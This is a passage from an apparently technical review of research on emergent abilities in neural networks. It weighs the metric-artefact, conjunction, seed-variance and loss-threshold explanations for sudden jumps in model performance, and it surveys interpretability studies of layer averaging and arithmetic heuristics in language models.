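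This is hard to apply to large models. Nanda and colleagues could define their measures only after decoding the finished network by hand, and the measures did not predict when the jump would come. The delay also occurred only when data was scarce. With enough examples, the network's performance on training sums and new sums improved together, though still sharply. Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, argue that explanations that begin with perfect memorisation are unlikely to apply when a model rarely sees an example twice, as is usual in studies of emergence. The parity experiments of Barak and colleagues are a better guide in that case, because their plateaus occurred on fresh data.

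### Tasks that need several abilities at once

In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) looked for conjunction in diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. Each image showed a circle or a triangle that was red or blue and large or small. They trained the model on four of the eight combinations: a large red circle and three variants that each changed one property. They then asked it for the other four. The hardest was a small blue triangle, which differs in two properties from even the closest training images.

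Okawa and colleagues scored each picture by multiplying the probabilities that its shape, colour and size were right. The model learned the training combinations first. Around the 20th pass through the data it began to produce blue shapes one change away from a training combination, and around the 40th the small blue triangle appeared suddenly. Adding the three probabilities instead gave a much smoother curve.

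The experiment shows that the whole task requires several abilities at once, but it does not show many small gains crossing a threshold. The network learned shape and size early and colour only late in training, so the jump in performance came mainly from one slow component. The score is also defined in a way that multiplies the accuracies of the components.

Okawa and colleagues add a formula for the general case. Suppose that a task needs n abilities, and that at every step of training the network has a probability p of acquiring each one it still lacks. If it never forgets, the probability that it has them all after t steps is

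P = (1 − (1 − p)^t)^n

With p = 0.1, this probability passes one half after 7 steps for a single ability, 26 steps for ten and 48 steps for a hundred. Combinations of more abilities therefore take longer to appear, but the time needed grows more slowly than the number of abilities, and a great many combinations become possible within a short time. The formula assumes that the abilities develop independently and at the same speed, but in the experiment their speeds differed.

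Okawa and colleagues found partial support in a check on photographs of faces, where the properties were gender, smiling and hair colour. The model generally took longer to learn combinations further from its training data, but it learned one new combination before it had mastered the ones in that data. They attribute this exception to an imbalance in the photographs. They say their setup, like a laboratory animal, is useful for forming hypotheses but not for drawing direct conclusions about large models.

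*Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (2024), a later paper by some of the same researchers, distinguishes having an ability (competence) from displaying it (performance). It tracks the order in which a diffusion model learns concepts. The researchers intervened on the model's internal signals as well as its inputs, and they interpret a sudden turn in its learning path as the point where a hidden ability appears. If they are right, a test that uses ordinary prompts may detect an ability only some time after the model has acquired it.

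Lubana and colleagues moved from images to an artificial language with a grammar and rules about which words go together, such as that a man can walk but a telephone cannot. They trained transformers on a stream of new sentences and on simple tasks involving them. Once a model had learned the grammar and the rules about word pairs, its scores on several narrower tasks began to rise suddenly and together. Their proposed definition of emergence therefore requires performance to improve non-linearly on several tasks at once, at the same time as the model learns some general structure in the data.

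To predict the timing of emergence, Lubana and colleagues used percolation, the theory of clusters that Brill applied to whole datasets. Their model is a network that links each thing to the properties that belong with it. In a random network of this type, one giant cluster forms when the number of links reaches about the square root of the number of possible pairs. With 900 things and 400 properties, there are 360,000 possible pairs, so the threshold is about 600 links. The model predicted how the point of emergence in the transformers would shift when they changed the structure of the language.

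In this experiment, very many small contributions do produce something general, as the claim proposes. They work synergistically, because a single link supports few inferences about other pairs, while a connected web of links allows inferences about pairs that never occurred together. Averaging the contributions would not produce the threshold. However, the experiment varied the amount of training data, so it does not show whether adding parameters has the same effect. Lubana and colleagues also knew which structure to look for because they had designed it. They deliberately do not define "structure" formally, and separate research would have to identify the structures that matter in natural language.

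### The effect of the seed

Graphs of emergent abilities usually show one trained model at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, first released in 2025, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained many models at each size, differing only in their random seed, to see how this would change the graph. They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, with 200 seeds at each size. They also trained networks to count upwards and tested them on sequences twice as long as any in training, with 250 seeds at each size.

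At many sizes, the runs split into two clusters, one that had mastered the longer problems and one that had largely failed. As the networks grew, the share of successful runs and their average accuracy both rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. A curve drawn from one run per size could be abrupt or almost straight, depending on which cluster each run fell into. Using the same seed number at every size does not prevent this, because networks of different sizes still get unrelated starting weights.

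A small calculation shows how easily this happens. Suppose that the chance of success at five successive sizes is 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent, and that every run either fails completely or succeeds completely. Average accuracy then rises in a straight line, but someone who trains one network at each size has a 57 percent chance of seeing a single clean jump from failure to success. Different researchers would see the jump at different sizes and might therefore report different critical scales.

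The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact-match accuracy with a measure that changes continuously, the model's highest loss on any token of the right answer, so the split was not an artefact of the metric. No network with fewer than three layers did well on the long additions, and the successful cluster appeared abruptly at three. Most runs began to succeed only at larger sizes, so an ability can become possible at a much smaller size than the one at which most runs learn it.

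On the counting task, wider networks did worse on average over part of the range. Fewer runs succeeded, although the successful ones continued to improve, and a single average would not show either change.

These clusters are evidence against averaging as the explanation for these abilities. If a wide network's competence came from many independent contributions, runs with different seeds should resemble one another, as they did in the wider networks that computed x². The clusters suggest that a network either learns a general procedure in a given run or doesn't, which fits both synergy and the all-or-nothing quanta of Michaud and colleagues. Zhao and colleagues compared the networks' scores and losses but didn't examine their internal workings, so their results don't distinguish between the two explanations.

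An experiment by Zhao and colleagues bears on whether larger networks converge on a general solution. The researchers trained transformers to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted two rules equally well. The correct rule of English moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, while a simpler, wrong rule moves whichever auxiliary comes first. They then tested the networks on sentences for which the two rules give different answers. In one series, networks with three layers scored around 70 percent, which means that they followed neither rule consistently. Networks with six layers were more consistent, but not always correct. Most scored 100 percent, while some scored zero because they followed the wrong rule.

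The experiment closest to a real language model used Qwen2.5, a family of released models. Zhao and colleagues gave the top of the network new random weights 80 times and retrained each copy on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 5 percent of the mixture, most copies of the model with half a billion parameters scored close to zero. At 10 percent the copies split into two clusters, and above 20 percent all of them scored at about the level of guessing or better. A model three times as large reached that level in every run at 10 percent. The split again appeared in the loss on the questions, but the distribution of ordinary training loss across copies had a single smooth peak.

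This supports the general point, but it is weaker evidence about knowledge or reasoning, because the two clusters differed mainly in whether the model answered in the required format. Randomizing the weights at the top of a trained model is also a small change compared with a new training run. Training a large model hundreds of times would be far too expensive, so nobody knows how many of the published jumps would still appear with a different random seed.

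### A reported jump in a small language model

In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong and Hong (2025) looked for abrupt changes in a model with only 3.6 million parameters. They trained it one character at a time on about 1.1 million characters of Shakespeare, with five seeds, and regularly had it generate text. Between passes 230 and 250, several measures changed together, although the loss showed nothing unusual. The average length of correctly formed words began to climb from about 1.5 letters to 2.5, and the variety of malformed words peaked and then collapsed. The fragments "y" and "yo" gave way to "you".

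Hong and Hong argue that a metric artefact could not make so many independent measures move at once, but they calculated all of these measures from the same generated text, so the measures are not independent evidence. They also generated most of the text by always taking the most probable next character, which introduces a threshold. If only two characters can follow "y" and the probability of "o" rises from 49 to 51 percent, the model switches from never writing "o" after "y" to always writing it. A smooth improvement in the model's predictions could therefore have produced the jump, and the smooth loss is consistent with this.

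The result could reflect conjunction, since a word is correct only if every letter is. Hong and Hong did not examine the network's internals, so they cannot say whether a new mechanism formed. They acknowledge this, and also that they used only one network design and one small body of text. Repeating the experiment but measuring the probabilities the network assigns to whole words, instead of having it generate text, would remove the threshold and show whether a jump remains.

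## Measurements of abilities across released language models

The debate about emergence began with graphs of test scores against scale. To make these graphs, researchers give the same test to a family of language models that share a design but differ in size, then plot each model's score against its number of parameters or the computation used to train it.

### The data of 2022

Wei and colleagues gathered published results for GPT-3 from OpenAI, LaMDA and PaLM from Google, Gopher and Chinchilla from DeepMind, and a family of models from Anthropic. Most of the tests used few-shot prompting, in which the prompt contains a few solved examples before a new question and the model gets no further training.

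Eight graphs became the standard illustration of emergent abilities. One showed scores on a mixture of three-digit addition, three-digit subtraction and two-digit multiplication, where GPT-3 scored close to zero until it reached 13 billion parameters, and LaMDA until it reached 68 billion. Others covered tasks such as unscrambling the letters of a word and answering questions in Persian. On MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects, models with up to about ten billion parameters did no better than guessing, while those with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

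A flat curve of performance against model size is weak evidence that larger models will also fail. For example, neither GPT-3 nor Chinchilla beat chance at any size on Word in Context, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3's developers suspected that the model's design was the cause and proposed training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without that change.

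Most of these curves have very few points, especially near the top, where many of the jumps occur.

| Family | Number of sizes | Two largest models (parameters) | Ratio of parameters | Ratio of training computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 8 | 13 and 175 billion | 13 | 14 |
| LaMDA | 13 | 69 and 137 billion | 2 | 5 |
| Gopher | 4 | 7.1 and 280 billion | 39 | 43 |
| Chinchilla | 4 | 7.1 and 70 billion | 10 | 66 |
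| PaLM | 3 | 62 and 540 billion | 9 | 9 |
| Anthropic | 4 | 12 and 52 billion | 4 | 4 |

Gaps this wide can make a smooth rise look like a jump. Suppose a Gopher model with 7.1 billion parameters gets 1 percent of answers right on a task that needs several correct tokens, and loss per token falls with model size at the rate Muennighoff and colleagues fitted. Under the p^k formula, the 280-billion-parameter model would then get 28 percent right, and the graph would have no point in between. LaMDA's results are harder to explain this way, because it has 13 sizes and its arithmetic scores stayed near zero over several orders of magnitude of computation.

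Two of Wei's co-authors also sorted the 210 tasks of BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of tests, by the shape of their curves. They judged 67 tasks emergent and 58 smoothly improving. On another 45, no model beat chance, and the remaining 40 fitted no group, for example because they had too few questions. The sorting depended partly on judgement. They classed a task about the periodic table as smoothly improving, while Schaeffer and colleagues use it as an example of a published emergent ability.

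Wei and colleagues found that arithmetic and mathematics had a relatively low share of emergent tasks. The highest shares were in analogical reasoning, telling apart the senses of a word, truthfulness, social reasoning and emotional understanding. If jumps came mainly from tasks that need many correct steps, arithmetic should have had a high share. Its low share is evidence against conjunction as a general explanation, but the evidence is weak because most categories had fewer than twenty tasks and every model still performed at chance on many of the multi-step tasks.

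### The same answers under other scoring rules

In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether the scoring rule had produced the jumps. They had four GPT-3 models, which OpenAI offered to the public at the time, multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and add pairs of four-digit numbers. The models had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. When the right answer had four or five digits, exact-match accuracy rose abruptly with model size. The same outputs showed steady improvement when scored by token edit distance.

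They also generated many more test questions, because a very low accuracy can look like zero on a short test. With the larger test, even the smallest model did better than chance on both tasks. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as the p^k formula predicts.

This is the most direct evidence for the metric explanation, because the models' outputs stayed fixed and only the scoring changed. But the largest model has 26 times as many parameters as the next largest, so the smooth curve is as sparsely sampled as the original jump.

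Schaeffer and colleagues could not query most of the other families, so they analysed published BIG-Bench results instead. They used a score that is high when most of the change happens in one step:

emergence score = ± (highest result − lowest result) / √(median squared change between neighbouring sizes)

The emergence score is positive if a family's highest result comes from a larger model than its lowest. A family that scores 0, 1, 2, 3 and 50 percent at five successive sizes gets a score of 50, while one that climbs from 0 to 50 percent in four equal steps gets 4.

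Of the 39 metrics that BIG-Bench's task designers preferred, at most five showed possible emergence by this measure. In Wei's hand-labelled list of emergent abilities, only four metrics did, and two of them, exact string match and multiple-choice grade, accounted for more than 92 percent of the cases. Multiple-choice grade gives a point if the model assigns its highest probability to the right option.

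The 92 percent figure is not fully conclusive, because if test designers used those two metrics for most tasks, most emergent abilities would appear under them whatever the cause. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that BIG-Bench often applies several metrics to the same task, so real jumps should have shown up under the others as well. They also warn that some jumps will occur by chance, since about 220 tasks, 40 metrics and ten model families make roughly 88,000 possible curves.

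"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also rescores LaMDA's outputs, which was possible because BIG-Bench had published them. On four tasks where LaMDA's performance jumped with scale under multiple-choice grade, the jumps disappeared under the Brier score.

Finally, they deliberately created jumps in networks that process images, where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to compress photographs and rebuild them, and the squared error fell smoothly as the networks grew. They then scored the networks by the share of photographs rebuilt with an error below a fixed cutoff, and this score stayed low before rising sharply. They got similar curves for networks that classify handwritten characters when they gave credit only if a network classified every image in a group correctly. These experiments prove that a scoring rule alone can create a jump, but they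 are no evidence about what caused the published jumps.

Schaeffer and colleagues say they do not rule out emergent abilities in language models. Schaeffer went further in an interview with Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, and said there was no evidence that "the whole is greater than the sum of its parts". Their experiments do not address that question, because re-scoring can show that an ability grew gradually, but such an ability may still depend on synergy, as parity did in the experiments of Barak and colleagues.

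### Replies to the metric explanation

Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think the work of Schaeffer and colleagues had fully dispelled the idea of emergence. On the forum LessWrong, one commenter objected that Schaeffer and colleagues had chosen edit distance after seeing the jumps, whereas test designers had chosen accuracy before anyone knew how it would change with scale. The commenter asked what anyone had ever successfully predicted with such metrics. Another participant answered that partial credit is an ordinary idea that nobody had to invent for the purpose, and predicted that edit distance and the Brier score would keep showing progress without jumps on most tests.

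Wei's blog post *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* treats prediction as the main issue. A smooth substitute metric would be very valuable if it let researchers forecast the score that users care about, but as of May 2023 Wei had seen no substantial evidence that one did. In the 2022 data, LaMDA's loss on the right answers to six BIG-Bench tasks improved with model size while the scores stayed near chance. The small models were therefore changing, but Wei and colleagues could not predict from the loss when the scores would rise.

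In the post, Wei also argues that the jumps don't come from plotting scale logarithmically, since GPT-3's arithmetic performance still rises sharply between 7 and 13 billion parameters on a linear axis. Wei concedes that the curve would probably be continuous with enough model sizes, but thinks the rise matters because extrapolating the flat part would not have predicted it.

### Plotting ability against loss

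In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues compared models by the loss each had reached in pretraining (its main training on general text) instead of by scale. They trained more than 30 models from scratch on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. The three main models had 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and were each trained on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens. Du and colleagues saved a copy of each model about every 43 billion tokens and ran 12 tests on every copy.

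Models with the same loss got nearly the same scores, whatever their size. On eight tests, including reading comprehension and general-knowledge questions, scores rose steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. Those four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of a set of school mathematics problems.

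The model with 1.5 billion parameters also scored above chance once its loss was low enough. So the ability did not require a particular number of parameters, and training on more text could make up for having fewer. This counts against the version of the claim in which the number of units alone produces the ability. In 28 shorter runs, with at most 6 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens, no model scored clearly above chance on the four tests.

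Du and colleagues then checked whether the threshold came from the scoring. For the two exams, they replaced accuracy with the probability of the correct option, which changes continuously, and the threshold stayed where it was. The Brier score improved earlier, but only from values worse than 0.75, the score for giving every option equal probability. They apply the same reasoning to the four LaMDA tasks on which Schaeffer and colleagues saw smooth improvement. If those Brier scores were divided by the number of options, as Du and colleagues suspect, only the largest LaMDA model did better than guessing on those tasks.

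The threshold is a bend in the curve, after which scores climb gradually, so it need not mark a sudden change inside the network. Du and colleagues tried continuous scores only on the two exams. The mathematics problems require a written solution with several steps, so the metric explanation could still apply to them. They also measured the threshold with only one collection of text and one network design. Even the largest Pythia model does no better than chance on MMLU, and the necessary curves for Meta's LLaMA models were not public.

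One rival explanation is that the models suddenly learned how to answer multiple-choice questions. Zhao and colleagues saw a similar effect in their retrained copies of Qwen2.5, which differed mainly in whether they answered in the required format. But RACE, a reading exam and one of the eight tests on which Du and colleagues found steady improvement, uses nearly the same format as MMLU. Du and colleagues think scores improved differently on the two tests because MMLU is harder, requiring the model to know the answer rather than find it in a supplied passage.

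### What a multiple-choice score measures

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced how a smooth loss turns into an irregular multiple-choice score. They used five model families and 12 tests, and followed each question through three stages of scoring:

1. Find the probability that the model gives to the right answer, out of everything it could write next.
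2. Divide this by the total probability of all the listed options.
3. Mark the question correct if the right option has the largest share.

At each stage, they measured how closely the result for each question correlated with training computation. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90 percent of questions at the first stage, 40 percent after the second, and fewer after the third. The Brier score did not help, because it uses the shares from the second stage.

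Scores become less predictable because they depend on how the model spreads probability over the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a four-option question a probability of 0.4. If the other 0.6 is spread evenly over the wrong options, the model answers correctly, but if it all falls on one of them, the model answers incorrectly. Forecasting the score therefore requires forecasting the probability of each wrong option too. Averaging over many questions does not remove the problem. A shift of probability between wrong options affects accuracy only if one of them is close to overtaking the right answer, so the shifts do not cancel as random errors would.

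The first-stage probability can rise without any gain in the ability to choose the right answer, so a gradual rise does not show that the ability grew gradually and that the later stages only distort this growth. Suppose a small model gives each of four options a probability of 0.001 and a larger one gives each 0.1. The right answer has become a hundred times more probable, but both models are still guessing, because the larger model has learned which answers are plausible in that context without learning which one is true.

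A similar problem affects the loss measured only over the listed options. On two-option questions, a model that assigns 99 percent probability to an option picked at random has an average loss of 2.31, while a model that assigns 50 percent to each option has a loss of 0.69. The second model is better calibrated but no better at identifying the correct answers.

Wei and colleagues found that on three multiple-choice tasks, larger LaMDA models had a lower loss on both the right and the wrong options. The two losses diverged only at the model size where accuracy rose. Du and colleagues cite a similar pattern that Xia and colleagues found in another model family, where predictions of right and wrong options improved together for most of training and diverged only near the end. The smooth improvement in these cases partly reflected something other than the ability being tested.

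A high correlation with computation does not show that improvement was gradual. If the probability of a right answer stayed at one level for the first half of the models and at a higher level for the rest, its rank correlation with computation would still be 0.87. A better measurement would track, for each question, how much more probable the right option is than the most probable wrong one across many model sizes. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues suggest fitting a separate trend to each wrong option, but leave open whether this is feasible, because the probability of the wrong options can vary by several orders of magnitude at the same probability of the right one.

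### Loss on single tokens

The loss on individual tokens of ordinary text avoids both problems, because it involves no list of options and no cutoff between right and wrong. Pythia is well suited to such measurements because its eight models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, were all trained on the same 300 billion tokens.

Michaud and colleagues tested their theory of quanta on the Pythia models and found that the loss on most tokens fell at several model sizes, while the loss on a few fell mainly at one. The tokens that improved over several sizes support the metric explanation, since exact match turns gradual gains on each token into a late rise in the score.

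The few tokens whose loss drops suddenly at one model size are the more interesting cases, because a scoring rule can't have caused those drops. Some of the drops may be due to the random seed, since there was only one main training run at each size. Even if they are real, they are too rare to account for most of a model's improvement.

Predicting ordinary text also rarely requires the abilities that people argue about. Most tokens are easy to predict from grammar or the topic, and a typical passage contains few that depend on three-digit addition. An ability could therefore appear suddenly and barely change these statistics.

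### How often a simple trend works

Forecasters would like to estimate a large model's test scores from the losses and scores of small ones. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, examined how often this is possible. They returned to 46 tasks for which Gadre and colleagues had published results, and looked for a trend of the form

y = a e^(cx) + b

Here y is the score on the task, x is the model's loss on a fixed sample of text, and a, b and c are constants fitted to the data. Only 18 of the 46 tasks (39 percent) followed such a trend closely.

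Lourie and colleagues sort the other 28 tasks into five types by how their scores changed as the loss improved: the scores got worse, changed direction, followed a trend obscured by noise, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose. Only the last type resembles an emergent ability. Smooth, predictable improvement on a single task is therefore less common than the smoothness of the loss suggests.

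Some of the irregularity came from how researchers ran the tests. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one project's models showed no trend because their losses covered too narrow a range, while a trend did appear in another project whose models covered a wider range. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, scores followed a clean trend in the project that offered more answer choices per question and changed direction in the other.

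The text used to measure the loss also mattered. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama, on a conversational question-answering test. At the same loss, RedPajama seemed to give better results when the loss was measured on web text, but C4 seemed better when it was measured on computer code. So Du and colleagues' finding that equal loss means equal ability is safe to apply only to models trained on the same text. Du and colleagues also warn that losses from different collections of text are not directly comparable.

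Average performance across many tasks is easier to forecast than performance on a single task. Gadre and colleagues found a clearer trend when they combined results from dozens of tests. This is consistent with individual abilities improving irregularly and at different times, but it helps little in predicting whether the next model will have a particular ability. Windows on Theory similarly notes that someone who could predict a planned model's loss exactly might still not know which tasks it would solve that a model with a tenth of the computation could not.

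### The trouble with training computation as an axis

Training computation was a reasonable horizontal axis for the 2022 graphs because models within a family used similar methods and data, but it was already less suitable for comparing families. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, Wei and colleagues found that PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance while GPT-3 with 175 billion and LaMDA with 137 billion did not, although PaLM had used less computation than either. They suggest that better data and a different design may explain the difference.

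The model size at which an ability appeared also changed as training methods improved. In one early result, training models to follow written instructions worsened the performance of models with 8 billion parameters or fewer and helped only at about 68 billion. Another group soon got similar behaviour from a model with 11 billion parameters. The threshold in the first result therefore depended on the training method and was not the minimum size needed for the ability.

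Ability is even less closely tied to training computation in later models. Du and colleagues point out that a LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters can beat the largest GPT-3 on MMLU even though it was trained with less computation. They attribute the higher score to more training text and better filtering.

Computation predicted ability imperfectly even among models trained on the same text. When Du and colleagues plotted the scores of their three main models against computation instead of loss, the points did not fall on one curve in most tests. Models trained with the same amount of computation can therefore differ in ability, and a jump in scores between two models from different years may come only from better data or training methods.

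### Which jumps the scoring rule explains

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. One reason for the disagreement is that the published cases are of several kinds. The 92 percent figure combines exact match with multiple-choice grade, and the evidence differs between these two scoring rules.

The metric explanation is strong for written answers scored by exact match. It accounts for GPT-3's arithmetic, where partial credit and longer tests both revealed gradual improvement. It is incomplete for LaMDA, because Wei and colleagues saw the loss bend on all three of the written tasks they checked, at the model size where accuracy began to rise. The bend was milder for arithmetic than for the phonetic alphabet, but the scoring rule could not have caused either bend.

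It is unclear whether the abilities measured by multiple-choice tests grow gradually. Choosing the option with the highest probability introduces a cutoff, so a small gain in the right option's probability can change the answer. Yet Du and colleagues still found a threshold on MMLU and C-Eval after removing the cutoff. The smooth measures that seem to contradict this result also improve when models get better at recognising plausible answers, so they don't show that the ability to pick the right one grew gradually.

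The metric explanation cannot account for scores that fall before they rise. *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* points to tasks on which performance worsens over several model sizes and then improves sharply. Exact match and similar scoring rules can make a steady improvement look more or less sudden, but they cannot turn it into a decline. The models' answers must have become worse in some way first, perhaps because medium-sized models had learned a misleading shortcut that larger ones overcame.

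The choice of scoring rule also does not easily explain why some techniques harm small models and help large ones. Asking a model to write out its reasoning before answering improved LaMDA's results on mathematical word problems only at about 68 billion parameters. Results with and without the written reasoning were scored by the same rule, so the rule alone does not explain why the better method changes with size. Conjunction, the need to get several steps right, might explain it. A long chain of reasoning gives a small model more chances to make a mistake, so it helps only when the individual steps are reliable enough. In that case the steps would become reliable gradually, but the threshold would be a real feature of the task.

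## Studies of how trained language models compute their answers

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study how a trained model arrives at its answers, which test scores don't show. They record the numbers that pass between the model's parts, then remove or replace some of the parts and see whether the answer changes. These experiments can directly test whether an ability comes from very many small contributions. If it does, the contributions should be visible inside the model, and removing any one of them should weaken the ability only slightly.

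For each token, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the hidden state, and every layer adds an update to it. Part of the update comes from attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to the current one. The rest comes from a block of neurons that processes each token separately. After the last layer, the model turns the hidden state into a score for every possible next token, and higher scores mean higher probabilities. Because all the parts add to the same list, researchers can estimate how much each one raised or lowered the score of the right answer.

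### Averaging across layers

Since each layer adds to a running total, a deep model could average over its layers much as a wide network averages over its units. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, compared this possibility with two others. (Three of the four also developed the theory of superposition.)

If layers work by composition, each layer builds on the one before, for example from grammar to meaning to reasoning, and a deeper model adds stages that a shallower one lacks. If they work by smooth refinement, they move the hidden state in small steps along a continuous path, and a deeper model follows the same path in finer steps. If they work by averaging, each layer makes its own noisy estimate of the whole change needed in the hidden state.

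To tell these apart, Liu and colleagues treated the hidden state as an arrow and measured how far each layer turned it, using about two million tokens of web text. In Pythia-410m, a 24-layer model with 410 million parameters, the first and last layers turned the arrow by nearly 90 degrees. For 99.6 percent of tokens, the layers in between each turned it by a small, roughly equal angle of about 26 degrees. For the other 0.4 percent, the middle layers barely changed it. The researchers looked at some of these tokens, and all of those were the first in their documents.

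The middle layers of deeper Pythia models made smaller updates, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers. Qwen2.5 and Meta's OPT models behaved in broadly the same way. If the layers worked by composition, easy tokens should instead stop changing early, and a deeper model should repeat the early layers of a shallower one before adding new ones.

Smooth refinement and averaging both predict small, even updates, but differ on their direction. On a smooth path, each update points in nearly the same direction as the one before, whereas averaging combines independent estimates with unrelated errors. Neighbouring updates in the language models had little similarity in direction, which favours averaging. Liu and colleagues did not consider this decisive, because they had no reference for how similar the updates should be. They therefore trained small networks with 6 to 48 layers to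 imitate a 128-layer teacher whose workings they controlled.

When all the teacher's layers were identical, its hidden state followed a smooth path, and the depth-dependent part of the loss in fully trained students fell in inverse proportion to the cube of the number of layers. When the teacher's layers were random and unrelated, its hidden state did not follow a smooth path. The loss then fell in inverse proportion to the number of layers, and the students' updates looked like those of the language models.

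Both rates follow from how errors add up. If each of ℓ layers contributes an independent error of size 1/ℓ, the total error is about 1/√ℓ, by the same argument as for wide networks. The loss depends on the square of this error, so it falls as 1/ℓ. Steps along a smooth path have errors of only 1/ℓ² each, which add up to about 1/ℓ^1.5 and give a loss of 1/ℓ³. Doubling the number of layers therefore halves this part of the loss under averaging and divides it by eight under smooth refinement.

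To measure the rate in language models, Liu and colleagues split the parameter term of the Chinchilla law into one term for the width m and another for the depth ℓ:

L = E + c₁/m^a + c₂/ℓ^b + c₃/D^d

They fitted this formula to 203 data points that other researchers had reconstructed from the Chinchilla results, after dropping the 40 points with the highest loss. The depth exponent b was 1.2 ± 0.3, or 1.1 ± 0.2 when they left the first and last layers out of the count. Both values are consistent with averaging and are far from 3.

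This is limited support for averaging. Width and depth grow together in the Chinchilla models, so their effects are hard to separate, and Liu and colleagues proposed the formula without deriving it. The comparison with an exponent of 3 also assumes that training has finished. In the small networks, smooth refinement also gave an exponent near 1 until late in training, and this phase lasted longest when the teacher put most of its probability on a few answers. The next token in ordinary text is often nearly certain, and developers usually stop training before the loss levels off, so smooth refinement remains possible.

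Even if averaging is the right account, the layers do different jobs. Liu and colleagues gave the largest Pythia model the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" and corrupted the signals for the tower's name, so the model no longer predicted "Seattle". They then restored the original hidden state one place at a time. The prediction recovered when they restored the state in either of two groups of layers, an earlier group that retrieves what the model has learned about the tower and a later one that extracts the city. They suggest that averaging happens within such groups, much as the units in Simon and colleagues' wide network formed clusters of near copies. Adding layers would then make existing functions more accurate without creating new ones.

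### The error that layers share

*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* leaves open why layers would come to act alike. Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose a reason in *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling from Nonlinearity in Attention*. They trained simplified transformers on prompts containing many labeled examples followed by a new input. The network had to find the two examples most similar to the new input and average their labels. They compared ordinary attention with linear attention. In ordinary attention, a non-linear step lets a head put almost all its weight on a few relevant tokens, whereas linear attention can't fully exclude the irrelevant ones.

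Extra layers stopped helping after the first one or two with linear attention. With non-linear attention, all the layers focused on the relevant examples, and the loss kept falling towards a floor. The gap between the loss and that floor was roughly inversely proportional to depth for every statistical structure the researchers gave the data.

In the basic version of this network, each layer makes its own prediction from the same examples, and the output is the mean of these predictions. The loss then splits exactly into two parts:

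loss = C + (A − C)/ℓ

A is the average squared error of a single layer's prediction. C is the average product of the errors of two different layers, which measures how much error they share. If A is 1 and C is 0.2, the loss is 1 with one layer, 0.28 with 10 layers and 0.208 with 100. Each added layer reduces the loss by less than the one before, and the loss can't fall below 0.2 because averaging doesn't remove shared error.

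Better components can lower this floor. In one setting, the floor was about 1.3 with non-linear attention and 23 with linear attention. Averaging over more linear layers could not have produced this gain, because it came from each layer being able to pick out the right examples.

Averaging is partly built into this design because the layers work in parallel. Peng and colleagues saw similar signs of inverse-depth scaling when they made the network more like a standard transformer, but they have not measured A and C in a language model, and they say the mechanism may not operate in language models.

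### Addition as many narrow rules

Arithmetic is a standard example of an emergent ability, and several groups have tried to work out how language models do it. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3 on problems such as 226 − 68. They replaced the output of one component at a time with its output for a different problem and recorded how the answer changed.

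In the Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, a few attention heads carry the numbers and the operator of an arithmetic problem to the final position, where neurons in the second half of the network produce the answer. About 1.5 percent of the neurons in each layer, or roughly 200, are enough to reproduce most of the model's performance on any one operation.

Most of these neurons follow a simple rule. For example, one responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91 percent of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to such rules. A single rule rarely determines the answer, but a few together can. If one rule raises the scores of results from 150 to 180 and another raises those of results ending in 8, only 158, 168 and 178 are raised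 by both, and a third rule can single out one of them. The researchers call this a bag of heuristics, because the rules are separate and work in no particular order.

They tested the idea by switching neurons off. Switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the problems the rule applies to by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 percent, and had less effect on other problems. Switching off neurons from all the rules relevant to a problem lowered accuracy far more. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

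This mechanism resembles the claim in one respect, since many small contributions add up to an answer that few of them could determine alone. But each rule supplies different information, so the contributions accumulate rather than being averaged, and the great majority of neurons hardly matter for a given operation. About 45 percent of the neurons that are important for each operation are important only for that operation.

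More rules do not guarantee a right answer. On average, the problems Llama 3 got wrong had more relevant neurons than the ones it got right, but the neurons' combined support for the correct answer was slightly weaker.

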